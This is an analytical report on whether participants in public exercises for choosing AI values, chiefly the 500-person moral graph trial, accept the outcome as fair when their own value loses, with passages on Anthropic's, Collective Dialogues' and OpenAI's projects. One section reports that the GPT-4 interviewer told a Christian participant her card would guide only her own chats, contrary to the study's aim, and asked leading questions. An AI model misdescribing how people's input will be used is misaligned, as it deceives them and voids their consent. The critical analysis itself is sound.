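# Do people accept an AI's values as fairly chosen when their own value loses? Evidence from representative samples

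## Process fairness, outcome fairness and losing: the terms and the measures

Since 2023, AI developers and research groups have asked samples of the public which values or rules a chatbot should follow. Participants disagree, so some see their preferred value ranked below another or dropped. Anyone who hopes that public input will make an AI system's values acceptable to the people who live with it has reason to care whether these participants still think the choice was fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports the best-known figure, from a trial with 500 Americans in which 89% thought the final result fair even if their own value had not won. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what the researchers asked, what participants may have meant by "fair", and how the losers answered when counted separately.

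### How chosen values reach a chatbot

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves. In one common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Another method starts from a document that sets out how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. In the constitutional method, a language model compares draft answers against the written principles, replacing many of the human comparisons.

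The alignment target is the written or structured statement of values that developers train a model to follow. Klingefjord and colleagues add that developers must be able to turn it into an objective function, a score that training increases. A public exercise changes who supplies the target's content and can leave the training method unchanged.

A target usually sets one default for everybody, and somebody will dislike it. In one of the trial's test prompts, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. A chatbot could point her to scripture, go through her medical options, encourage her to decide for herself, or decline to advise. Declining is also a choice, and people who disagree about abortion will not all want the same response.

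Tailoring the chatbot to each user helps, but it can't satisfy every preference. One participant, a Christian who regarded abortion as murder, approved the summary of her value only for conversations with fellow Christians. She said that a chatbot that encouraged Muslims or Buddhists in their own faith would violate hers. Because her preference was about how the chatbot treats other people, no personal setting can satisfy it without overriding their preferences.

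### Three questions about one result

The chatbot that interviewed this participant turned her remarks into a values card, a short description of what a person pays attention to when making a choice based on a value. Her card, titled "Religious Adherence", was an instruction for ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. Suppose someone called Ruth submits the same card, and a card instructing ChatGPT to support the girl's own decision ranks above it. Researchers could ask Ruth three different questions.

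Process fairness is whether the way of deciding was fair. Ruth might well think it was, because the interviewer let her explain herself, the card captured what she meant, and her vote counted as much as anyone's.

Outcome fairness is the fairness of the decision itself, whether or not Ruth wanted it. Ruth could again say yes, because the chatbot talks to people of every faith and none, and leaving the decision to the girl imposes nobody's religion on her. Ruth could also say no, because the girl introduced herself as a Christian and an answer that ignores her faith fails her.

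Outcome favourability is how close the decision comes to what Ruth wanted. She wanted religious guidance and got something else, so favourability is low, however fair she finds the rest.

Research on workplaces supports the separation. In *Organizational Justice* (2012), a review of about forty years of work, Colquitt notes that people ask "Was that fair?" as well as "Was that good?". Hundreds of studies, he reports, have found perceptions of fairness distinct from favourability and satisfaction. Process fairness and outcome fairness are still related, however, and ratings of the two on the usual scales correlate in the .50s, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

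Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, put outcome fairness and material benefit under the label "outcome favorability" because the two behaved alike in the studies they reviewed. That is reasonable for pay, where people tend to overestimate their own contribution and so find a larger reward fair. But for an AI system's values, merging the terms would hide the people of interest, who dislike the result but still call it fair.

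Political scientists also use the term losers' consent, which means that people who wanted a different decision accept the one made as binding or legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) brought the term into research on AI-assisted decision-making. Consent involves more than judging the process fair. Ruth may find no fault with the process and still refuse to let her children use the chatbot.

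### Measuring the judgements

The quickest measure is a single yes-or-no or agree-or-disagree question. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether their value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph, a network of values cards in which a link records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context. A participant whose value lost could say yes because she trusts the counting or because she now thinks the other card is better, and the researchers could not tell which. They also lost information on their other survey questions by counting 4 or above on a five-point scale as agreement. A group of losers who all chose 4 would be recorded the same way as a group of winners who all chose 5.

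Multi-item scales ask about one judgement in several ways and combine the answers. Colquitt's 2001 scale draws on two older ideas about process. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied legal disputes, argued in 1975 that people find a procedure fair when they can voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. Gerald Leventhal's 1980 list of criteria for a fair process includes consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, ethical conduct and correctability, the chance to correct a wrong decision. Colquitt's scale measures process fairness, outcome fairness, respectful treatment and honest explanation. In two samples, treating these as four separate dimensions fitted the answers better than using one, two or three. *Justice at the millennium*, a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that such dimensions were moderately to highly related, but that each still helped explain how fairly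 people think they have been treated.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) adapted the process items for a study in which 746 people helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Participants answered questions such as "Have you had influence over the outcome" on a five-point scale from "to a small extent" to "to a large extent". Other items covered freedom from bias, consistency, accurate information and ethical standards. None covered correctability, although losing participants have more reason than most to care about it.

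The same questionnaire had separate items for satisfaction with the outcome and satisfaction with the process, which single-question surveys don't distinguish. It had no item on outcome fairness, however, and items from workplace scales can't easily fill that gap. In a bank survey that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, employees rated how fairly the company had rewarded them for their effort, but people don't earn a chatbot's default through effort. An item for AI values needs another standard, perhaps whether the default treats people of different beliefs evenly. Ruth's two possible answers show how much the responses would depend on the standard the researchers chose.

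Using several items also helps researchers find wording problems that they could not detect from answers to a single item. They usually check with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a set of items rise and fall together. Fulay and colleagues obtained 0.93 for five items on willingness to abide by decisions and 0.78 for three items on trust, including "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process." Their three items on feeling heard reached only 0.55. They suspected one badly worded statement, which participants had to reject to say that the proposals reflected their views.

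Feeling heard may be separate from other aspects of process fairness. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tested Colquitt's scale in a public-sector setting and found signs of a separate factor for voice. For example, a participant could feel that an interviewing chatbot had listened thoroughly and still doubt that the votes were counted properly.

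Favourability is sometimes measurable without asking about feelings at all. In simulations with AI-generated participants, Anthis and colleagues compared the budget each participant wanted with the budget the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences across priorities)

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got four equal shares of 25 is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. These differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. Values cards have no such natural unit, so a researcher has to use a cruder measure, such as whether a person's card won.

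### A model with four coefficients

A simple equation relates the pieces:

rating = a + b(process) + c(favourability) + d(process × favourability)

Process is 0 for a weaker procedure and 1 for a better one, and favourability is 0 for people whose value lost and 1 for people whose value won. The rating can be process fairness, outcome fairness or willingness to accept the result. The table uses invented numbers on a five-point scale, with a = 2.5, b = 1.5, c = 1.5 and d = −1.

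| | Losers | Winners | Winner-loser gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker process | a = 2.5 | a + c = 4.0 | c = 1.5 |
| Better process | a + b = 4.0 | a + b + c + d = 4.5 | c + d = 0.5 |

The coefficient a is the losers' rating under the weaker process, and b is how much the better process raises that rating. The coefficient c is the gap between winners and losers under the weaker process, and d is the change in that gap under the better process. Here d is negative because the better process raises losers' ratings by 1.5 points and winners' by 0.5. If d were zero, the better process would raise both groups' ratings equally and the gap would stay the same.

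Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review of 45 independent samples from laboratories, courts and workplaces provides evidence on the sign of d. Process fairness usually mattered more to people who did badly, as in the table. The studies they tabulate all found a significant interaction. The review gives no average effect size because they judged the ratings too varied to pool.

The sign also depends on what people are rating. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2003) found in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations* that a fair process made the result matter more to how people judged themselves. Someone who loses a rigged contest can blame the rigging. If Ruth's value loses in a process she trusts, where participants are meant to pick the wiser value, she may think better of the process and worse of her own judgement.

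If the rating is process fairness, the process term has to be something the researchers varied, such as whether people saw one another's reasons. Otherwise, the same opinion would be both the process term and the rating. If both terms are opinions from the same questionnaire, their correlation makes the coefficients b and c unstable from one study to the next. Losers may also differ from winners before the exercise begins, for example by trusting technology companies less, and only randomly assigning the result rules this out as an explanation for their different ratings.

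A study also needs both winners and losers. Fulay and colleagues showed every participant a decision that went against them, which is a good way to study losers but cannot measure c or d. One of their interviewees said that a favourable result would prove that "they must have listened" and an unfavourable one would mean the opposite, which shows why c matters.

A high average can hide a large gap between winners and losers. Suppose that 100 people take part, 80 of them hold the winning value, and 90 call the process fair, so the published figure is 90%. Those 90 could be all 80 winners and only 10 of the 20 losers, a gap of 50 percentage points. They could also be 72 winners and 18 losers, which is 90% of each group and no gap. The larger the winning side, the less the average depends on the losers. A small gap doesn't show that people accept the process either, because winners and losers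 may be equally likely to call it unfair.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Every measure so far records what people believe. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is entitled to acceptance, while normative legitimacy is whether it is entitled to acceptance, whatever people believe. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say they study perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it.

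How fair a process seems can differ from how fair it is. Fulay and colleagues showed participants simulated decisions, and gave some of them a display of other people's views that the researchers had sampled to match the result. Those who saw the display trusted the legitimacy of the votes more, although the votes had decided nothing. The deception was sensible experimental design, and the result shows that a presentation can raise trust in a decision that nobody made. People can also distrust a fair process, as when the losers of a properly run election call it stolen.

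Political theorists also divide legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy concerns who was heard and how their contributions counted. Output legitimacy concerns the quality of the result: whether it compares well with what other processes produce, whether it is a sound compromise among the groups affected, and whether anyone can verify it. Either kind can be perceived or normative. Ruth can report how the interviewer treated her, but she can't easily judge who was never invited.

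Output is even harder for participants to judge, because a card or a constitution is only an instruction, and people are affected by what the trained model does. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether an appropriate group had been consulted, collected opinions only about the graph, and left training a model on it to later work.

### Deliberation and polling

A poll adds up the views people hold when they are asked. A process is deliberative when participants hear one another's reasons, can answer them, and have the chance to change their minds before the group decides. In the tradition that Anthis and colleagues summarise, legitimate collective decisions rest on this kind of reasoned exchange, in which better arguments prevail over coercion and bargaining power. The standard form is the mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble a population, which learns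 about a question, discusses it and makes recommendations.

Public exercises on AI values often fall between an ordinary poll and a group discussion. On Polis, an online tool, people submit short statements and vote on each other's, but cannot reply to them. In the moral graph trial, participants read stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The stories included reasons, which ordinary polls don't, but GPT-4 wrote the stories and the participants never talked to each other. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

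The difference matters to people whose value loses. Ruth can learn from a poll that she was outnumbered, but in a deliberation she can also learn why and tell the others what she thinks they have missed. One person whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed had seen only the result and wanted to know the other side's reasoning, which might turn out to be legitimate and even persuasive.

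## The moral graph trial with 500 Americans

The 89% figure comes from a trial that Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman ran in 2023 with money from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company gave $100,000 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Ryan Lowe, the third author of the 2024 paper, did most of his work on it while he was a researcher at OpenAI.

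After a pilot with 50 people, the team recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, which finds paid participants for online studies. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the sample as representative by age, sex and political affiliation, but Prolific (2024) lists sex, age and ethnicity in its account of the study.

### From an opinion to a values card

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, all of which the team chose to be divisive. One is the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent asks how to handle a 10-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. The third is a request to describe the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

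A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked how ChatGPT should respond, and kept asking questions until it could write a values card. People often opened with a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot was instructed to find out what the person behind the slogan pays attention to when making a choice. It could ask about a decision the participant had faced, the good thing a rule protects, or someone the participant admires. One card from the parenting scenario, "Igniting Curiosity", directs ChatGPT to notice when the user's eyes light up with interest and to look for chances to guide them towards their passions. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

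Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) explain in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design post from before the trial, that the interview should filter out the goals of groups and surface motives that other people can relate to. Someone who arrives advocating white supremacy might leave with a card about protecting their community. Two people who would fight over a policy may therefore submit compatible cards. This makes agreement easier to find, but before anyone ranks anything, it also removes part of what a participant wanted, and the fairness question at the end doesn't cover that loss.

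The software also merged similar cards. If following a new card would mean attending to exactly the same things as following an existing one, the participant saw the existing card and rated how well it fitted. When the team later checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt well represented by theirs. The 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct cards, or about six people per card.

### From cards to winners

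Participants next saw cards from other people and picked those they thought wise for ChatGPT to consider. Then they read three of GPT-4's stories, each about a narrator who had moved from one value to another, and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the narrator had become wiser.

In a moral graph, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may capture what really mattered about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. For instance, participants agreed that "Igniting Curiosity" was wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when a child lacks motivation, because both are meant to give the child a sense of achievement, and curiosity does this better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because neither can replace the other. So when your value loses,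 other people think a different value serves its purpose better, which may be easier to accept than being outvoted.

According to the paper, a link required a majority of participants to agree that one value was wiser. Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) describe a stricter test in *OpenAI x DFT*, their first report on the trial. They rejected a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of 71 candidate links with enough votes, they dropped 2 as contested. The graph in the paper has 100 links, and neither document explains the difference. Each link rests on few people. Five hundred participants reading three stories each could make at most 1,500 judgements, which is an average of 15 per link if every story was about a pair that passed the test.

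The team found the winning values with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. PageRank treats each link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from pages that other pages link to.

A small example shows how it works. Take the two parenting cards above and an invented third, "Learning Together". Suppose that 12 of 15 people think a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity has become wiser, and that 9 of another 15 think the same about a move from curiosity to learning together. Both pairs have a majority, so the graph has two links:

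Inspiring Discipline → Igniting Curiosity → Learning Together

Each card starts with 1 point and receives 85% of the score of any card that links to it. The 85% is the usual setting, and a card that links to several others would split its contribution among them.

- Inspiring Discipline: 1
- Igniting Curiosity: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- Learning Together: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

"Learning Together" wins with 9 votes, although "Igniting Curiosity" had 12. A parent who submitted the discipline card has lost to the winning card even though nobody compared the two.

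In their design post, Edelman and Klingefjord argue that votes can be passed along because if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, she has in effect endorsed Betty's judgement on the subject, including Betty's view that Carla's value is wiser still. This argument is weakest where it moves from Betty's value to her judgement, since Alice may like one of Betty's values and distrust her on everything else. Edelman and Klingefjord saw a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and proposed an adjustable limit on how far a vote could be passed along. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the assumption behind passing votes along seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research.

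The counting rule affected how values ranked in the trial itself. In 60 conversations, participants told the chatbot they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those conversations. As votes came in, this card climbed the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives expertise more weight without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. A participant whose card ranked lower as a result might think a simple count would have been fairer.

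### One number, three descriptions

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% result in three places, and each description is of a different finding.

| Where in the paper | What participants judged | What a "yes" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Whether the final moral graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted wisest | The whole result is fair |
| Section on legitimacy | Whether their card was in a fair position, shown with one neighbour that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise | The placing of one card is fair |
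| Appendix on ideology | Whether, as holders of a less wise value, they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own | The winning value is better than mine |

Ruth, the imaginary participant whose religious card lost, could give any mixture of answers. She might accept her card's position because most people clearly voted the other way, but still find the graph unfair because its religious branches all lead to personal conscience. Or she might think both are fair and still be sure that her value is better, which is what people usually hope for from a good loser. She would have trouble judging the whole graph, though, because she saw only her own card and two neighbours out of 85.

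The appendix describes a change of mind instead. If Ruth now prefers the winning value, she no longer has a loss to accept. A process that led 89% of people in her position to change their minds would be remarkably persuasive. But the people who had lost and still disagreed would then be among the other 11%, and the paper doesn't report how fair they found the process.

The three descriptions probably refer to one survey question, since the appendix cites the legitimacy section as the source of its number. That section also gives the fullest account of what participants saw, so "my card is in a fair position" is the safest reading.

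Even this reading leaves it unclear who answered. A card at the top of its branch has no wiser neighbour to display, and a card at the bottom has no less wise one. If everyone who answered saw both neighbours, none of them held a top card, and each one's value had won one comparison and lost another. If the team changed the display for top cards, the 89% includes people whose values won. Some participants may have had no position to judge, since Prolific describes a last screen that placed a participant's value in the graph only if the value was part of it.

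The paper doesn't give the exact wording of the question, the number of people who answered it, or a separate figure for participants whose values lost. With their first report, Edelman and Klingefjord announced an open release of data about the participants, their experience and their contributions. If the release includes the fairness answers, anyone could break them down by the position of each participant's card.

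### How low the losers' rate could be

Without that recount, arithmetic can still set limits. Suppose that all 500 people answered, that a share w of them held winning values, and that every winner said "fair". The rate among losers is then

losers' rate = (0.89 − w) / (1 − w)

| Share of participants with winning values (w) | Losers who said "fair" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 50% | 78% |
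| 80% | 45% |

These are the lowest possible rates for each w, because each winner who said "unfair" would mean that one more loser said "fair". If the team asked only losers, the rate is 89%.

The share of winners was probably not very large. If ten of the 85 cards won and had the average number of holders, about 12% of participants would have been winners, and at least 87% of losers would have said "fair". Winning cards may have been more popular than average, which would raise the share of winners. But more than 78% of all participants would have needed a winning card for fewer than half of the losers to have said "fair".

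Missing answers could matter more. If 400 of the 500 responded, 89% of them would be 356 people, or 71% of all participants. Nobody would know what the other 100 thought, and people annoyed with a study may be less likely to answer questions about it.

So most losing participants who answered very probably did say "fair". The greater doubt is about what they were agreeing to.

### The other survey results and the Polis groups

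This figure is easy to confuse with another from the survey, the 89.1% of participants who felt well represented by the process. The related question that Klingefjord and colleagues quote is whether the values participants "submitted and voted for" expressed what they care about, and a person can say yes to that whether or not those values won. The survey also found that 75.2% gained respect for the other participants and 70.3% learned something about other people's values.

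Edelman and Klingefjord also broke some answers down by party. Republicans agreed even more strongly than Democrats that the values expressed what they care about, and were more willing to trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT. Democrats gained more respect for other participants than Republicans did. These are good signs in a study about abortion and the Capitol riot, since people may find it easier to lose to those they respect, but none of the questions was about having one's own value lose.

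One analysis partly addresses the worry that the interview removes what people really want. The team had a language model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found no correlation between that rating and how well the participant later thought the values expressed what they cared about. On the whole, people who opened with slogans did not feel that the chatbot had misrepresented their views. However, the question also covered other people's cards that they had voted for, so they could have been thinking of those when they answered.

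For comparison, the team ran two exercises, with 300 Americans in each, on Polis, the platform Anthropic had used to collect public rules for its chatbot. One group got Anthropic's question and the first 25 of Anthropic's starting statements. The other group discussed how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, with 25 opening messages from the moral graph trial as starting statements. Moral graph participants gave higher ratings than the Polis groups on every relevant question.

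That is reasonable evidence that people like the moral graph exercise as a whole more than Polis, but it can't show which part they like. Moral graph participants have a private conversation with an attentive interviewer, get a polished summary of their own thoughts, and read stories that explain other people's values, while Polis participants vote on strangers' short statements. In the abortion group, those statements included the raw opening messages that the interview is designed to move people beyond. The interview alone might account for the whole difference. Adding a group that had the interview and then held an ordinary vote on the cards would separate the interview's effect from that of the rest of the process. Other variations in the process would also help separate them, and one reader asked about such variations in the comments on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the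 post that introduced the paper on LessWrong.

The comparison also provides no baseline for the 89%, because only the moral graph participants answered the question about a fair position. It is unknown how many Polis participants would have called their own result fair.

### A participant who lost

The paper includes the full interview with the Christian participant who didn't want ChatGPT to encourage other faiths. Her first message began "Do what Jesus would want you to do", and the language model rated it the most ideological answer to the abortion question.

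When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled being scared in college when she thought she was pregnant. She would have had an abortion then, but she said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. She now looked to the Bible when she didn't know what to do. The chatbot used these answers to produce her "Religious Adherence" card, which doesn't include her belief that abortion is murder.

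When she objected that the card would have ChatGPT support false religions, the chatbot replied that the card was specific to her personal values and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She refused again. When the chatbot asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she accepted the card for use with fellow Christians. The chatbot thanked her for submitting it, but the card as printed does not include her condition.

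Participants knew that they were helping to create guidance for ChatGPT, but when this participant tried to refuse, the chatbot told her that her card would affect only her. That was at odds with the purpose of the study. Edelman and Klingefjord wanted one model that people of all political groups and cultures could consider wise, and Klingefjord told Prolific that the team hoped to avoid a future with a thousand models, each tuned to individual preferences.

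This weakens her consent in two ways. She approved the card on a false description of its use, so her approval does not extend to putting it in a shared graph. And if she believed the chatbot, the card's rank would hardly have mattered to her, since a card that guides only her own chats works the same wherever it ranks. She could then have called its position fair without accepting any decision about how ChatGPT treats other people. That would not be losers' consent, which requires accepting a decision as binding, because she would have thought the ranking bound nobody. This is a single transcript, and the paper has no count of how many other participants received the same assurance.

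Her card ended up in a part of the graph about religion, below the winner, "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under the winning card, ChatGPT would consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success, because the winner is less ideological than her card and other participants widely endorsed it as wiser. The winner does reflect part of her interview, in which she described her own faith as growing over time. But it leaves the decision about abortion to the girl's conscience, while the participant had started from the belief that God had already decided it. ChatGPT would also guide a Muslim or a Buddhist in their own faith, which she had refused twice.

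The paper does not report whether she found her card's position fair. She may well have, but acceptance is hardest to infer from an average when people hold their view as a moral conviction.

### Stories that argue for the change

The links that determined who lost depended on stories written by GPT-4, and the team designed these stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Before writing a story, GPT-4 had to work out what both values were "really about" and what the move from one to the other had clarified. In the example that Klingefjord and colleagues print, the narrator used to live by discipline and felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, the narrator concluded that curiosity was the better and more sustainable way to grow. A participant who answered that this person had not become wiser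 had to contradict the narrator's account of their own life.

One could easily write a story in the other direction, in which a young woman drifts between enthusiasms until a strict teacher's routine helps her finish something, and she realises that she had lacked discipline. If participants also said that she had become wiser, the link from discipline to curiosity would be better evidence about GPT-4's writing than about the two values. Only 2 of the 71 links were contested, but that doesn't rule this out, because we would expect so few whether people really agreed or the stories were persuasive.

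Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model could bias the method and that how far a convincing story can sway people still needs testing. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would be an improvement, although whoever selected the stories could still favour one direction.

The interview has a similar weakness. In their design post, Edelman and Klingefjord worried that the chatbot could "lead the witness" or even plant values that suit whoever runs the system. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which is behind the trial, has since written in *Our Tech* that the interview double-checks to avoid this. The printed transcript gives some reason to doubt that the check works. The chatbot asked the Christian participant whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she replied, in nearly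 the same words, that it did both. That question was itself leading, so it is a poor check on earlier leading questions. A better check would be to have human interviewers talk to some of the same participants and then compare the cards.

The method also does not resolve the hardest conflicts. If rival groups vote for whatever protects their own interests, their votes should produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and ignored its links when they combined the votes. They acknowledge that their process cannot resolve such cycles, and suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote instead. This limit is sensible, but it means that participants gave their opinion of a graph that did not settle the questions where one side has to lose outright, which are the ones where losers are most likely to call a result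 unfair.

### No trained model and no consequences

The participants judged a diagram, not a trained chatbot. The paper includes a sample conversation in which GPT-4, guided by the winning cards, advises a parent whose child doesn't want to take Ritalin, but an author played the parent.

People may find it easier to accept losing on a diagram than in a chatbot's answers. Ruth could think it fair that her card sits below one about conscience, but feel quite differently when ChatGPT encourages her niece to make up her own mind about an abortion. Edelman and Klingefjord wrote in 2023 that participants had evaluated "the process alone", and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked. They did not estimate by how much. Some losers might instead be pleasantly surprised, since a tactful answer from a chatbot may bother them less than the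 title of the card behind it.

Some participants thought they were influencing a real product, though that is very different from living with the result. One wrote "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT", and both Republicans and Democrats thought their contributions would probably help make a wiser version of it.

Edelman's *Democratic Process Analysis Questions*, a list of draft questions for judging democratic processes, includes whether a process disregards minority views that are very important to that minority. That question would have been useful here, but the published survey results don't cover it. The 11% who did not agree could include a small group who lost something they cared about deeply.

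### Plans for a larger run

In October 2023, Edelman and Klingefjord planned a larger graph, covering 100 questions instead of 3, with participants from around the world. They estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. In January 2024, Klingefjord told Prolific that they were looking into a graph ten times the size of the first. In their March paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said that they were training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether people preferred using it.

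The larger graph seems to have been a different kind of project. In *Wise AI*, a proposal on a funding site, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, train an open model on it and pay workers to evaluate the model. The final report on that site contains no results and refers readers to the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter. The institute's *Research Applications* page also describes the project as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", which suggests that a language model, not new participants, would supply most of the values. None of the titles of the newsletter's most popular posts up to February 2026 announces a second run with human participants. The more recent posts are mostly about markets, institutions and the character of AI models.

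A repeat of the trial could give better evidence than the 89% figure without recruiting ten times as many people. It would need to ask participants whose value cards lost, separately from everyone else, whether they still prefer their own value and whether they think the result is fair anyway.

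## Other exercises in which the public chose rules for AI

The moral graph trial is one of several projects in which ordinary people have helped write rules for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run or paid for others, and in 2026 a county in Washington State hosted one about its own use of AI. The projects differ most in how a proposal can lose. A moderator may remove it, it may fall short of a threshold, or the company that asked for it may reject it. In several projects, participants had finished their part before anyone knew which proposals had failed.

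### Rules that need support in every group

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as representative by age, gender, income and geography, although participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements.

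Only 275 statements were left after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, and removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. People whose statements duplicated others lost little, because the idea stayed in, but other removals took out the idea itself. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the project, gives the example of a statement that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. Removing it was reasonable, because a constitution can't control who uses a chatbot, but the idea was excluded without being voted down.

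The remaining statements had to pass a test called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, with 708 and 386 people. The score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765 and is included. A statement with 85% in both groups narrowly fails with 0.7225, and one with 100% in one group and 70% in the other fails with 0.70. A "pass" counts against a statement as much as a "disagree" does, so a statement can also fail because many people were unsure.

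*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* puts it: "a kind of rule by the majority".

Outnumbered people don't get their rule, but most majorities wouldn't have gotten theirs either. A statement with 80% agreement in both groups scores only 0.64. Even if everyone voted and everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, about 107 people in the smaller group, roughly a tenth of all participants, could have kept it out. In the larger group, it would have taken about 196 people.

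Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to make training more likely to work, and fairness had little to do with it. They wanted a document about as long as the constitution that Anthropic had already written for its chatbot Claude. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. Whether a participant's statement lost therefore depended partly on how much Anthropic had written earlier. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off fell close to the middle of the ranking.

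Some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because they had little support. Others failed because the groups disagreed. The researchers had supplied 21 statements to start the voting, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither was included in the constitution. The finished constitution has a principle about the common good and another about human autonomy, but nothing about which should prevail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

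The Collective Dialogues team, which had one of OpenAI's ten grants, also looked for agreement across groups but used demographic groups. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wrote guidelines with the US public on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each topic took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 people:

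1. A group of 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers.
2. The team scored each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. GPT-4 turned the best answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the team kept 7 to 15.
3. Experts suggested revisions and additions.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 commented on the draft, and the team revised it again.
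5. About 1,000 people said whether they supported each clause and the policy as a whole.

An idea could lose in the second step because one demographic group disliked it or because the team left it out. The final vote measured support but did not remove any clauses, so one on medical information stayed in with 63% support.

The project's best-known result is that each of the three policies, taken as a whole, had at least 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Support was lowest, at 72%, among Independents for the policy on medical advice and among Republicans for the one on vaccines. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95% of all participants, and Konya and colleagues don't break these figures down by party.

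In its review of the grant programme, OpenAI reports that every session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict what an assistant could answer, whatever the question. They strongly disagreed with the results of majority voting. Scoring a clause by its support within each demographic group could easily miss these people. For example, 90% of participants supported a clause telling the assistant to refuse information on weapons or combat tactics that could help someone commit violence. If the other 10% were spread evenly across ages, religions and parties, support would be 90% in every group and the clause would look almost uncontroversial. Polis might identify such people, but only if they also voted alike on enough other statements to form a group.

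Support for the medical policy was at least 70% in every demographic group, but it differed more by attitude to AI, which Konya and colleagues also measured. Of those more excited than concerned about AI, 87% supported the policy and 5% opposed it. Of those more concerned than excited, 54% supported it and 27% opposed it. If the team had counted attitudes to AI among its groups, the policy's lowest score would have been 54%.

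### When the company has the last word

In these two projects, when people's preferences lost, it was mostly because of other participants' preferences or the organisers' editing. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company could also reject a preference that participants broadly shared.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible responses. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants did not read the Model Spec. They ranked the responses, explained their rankings, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

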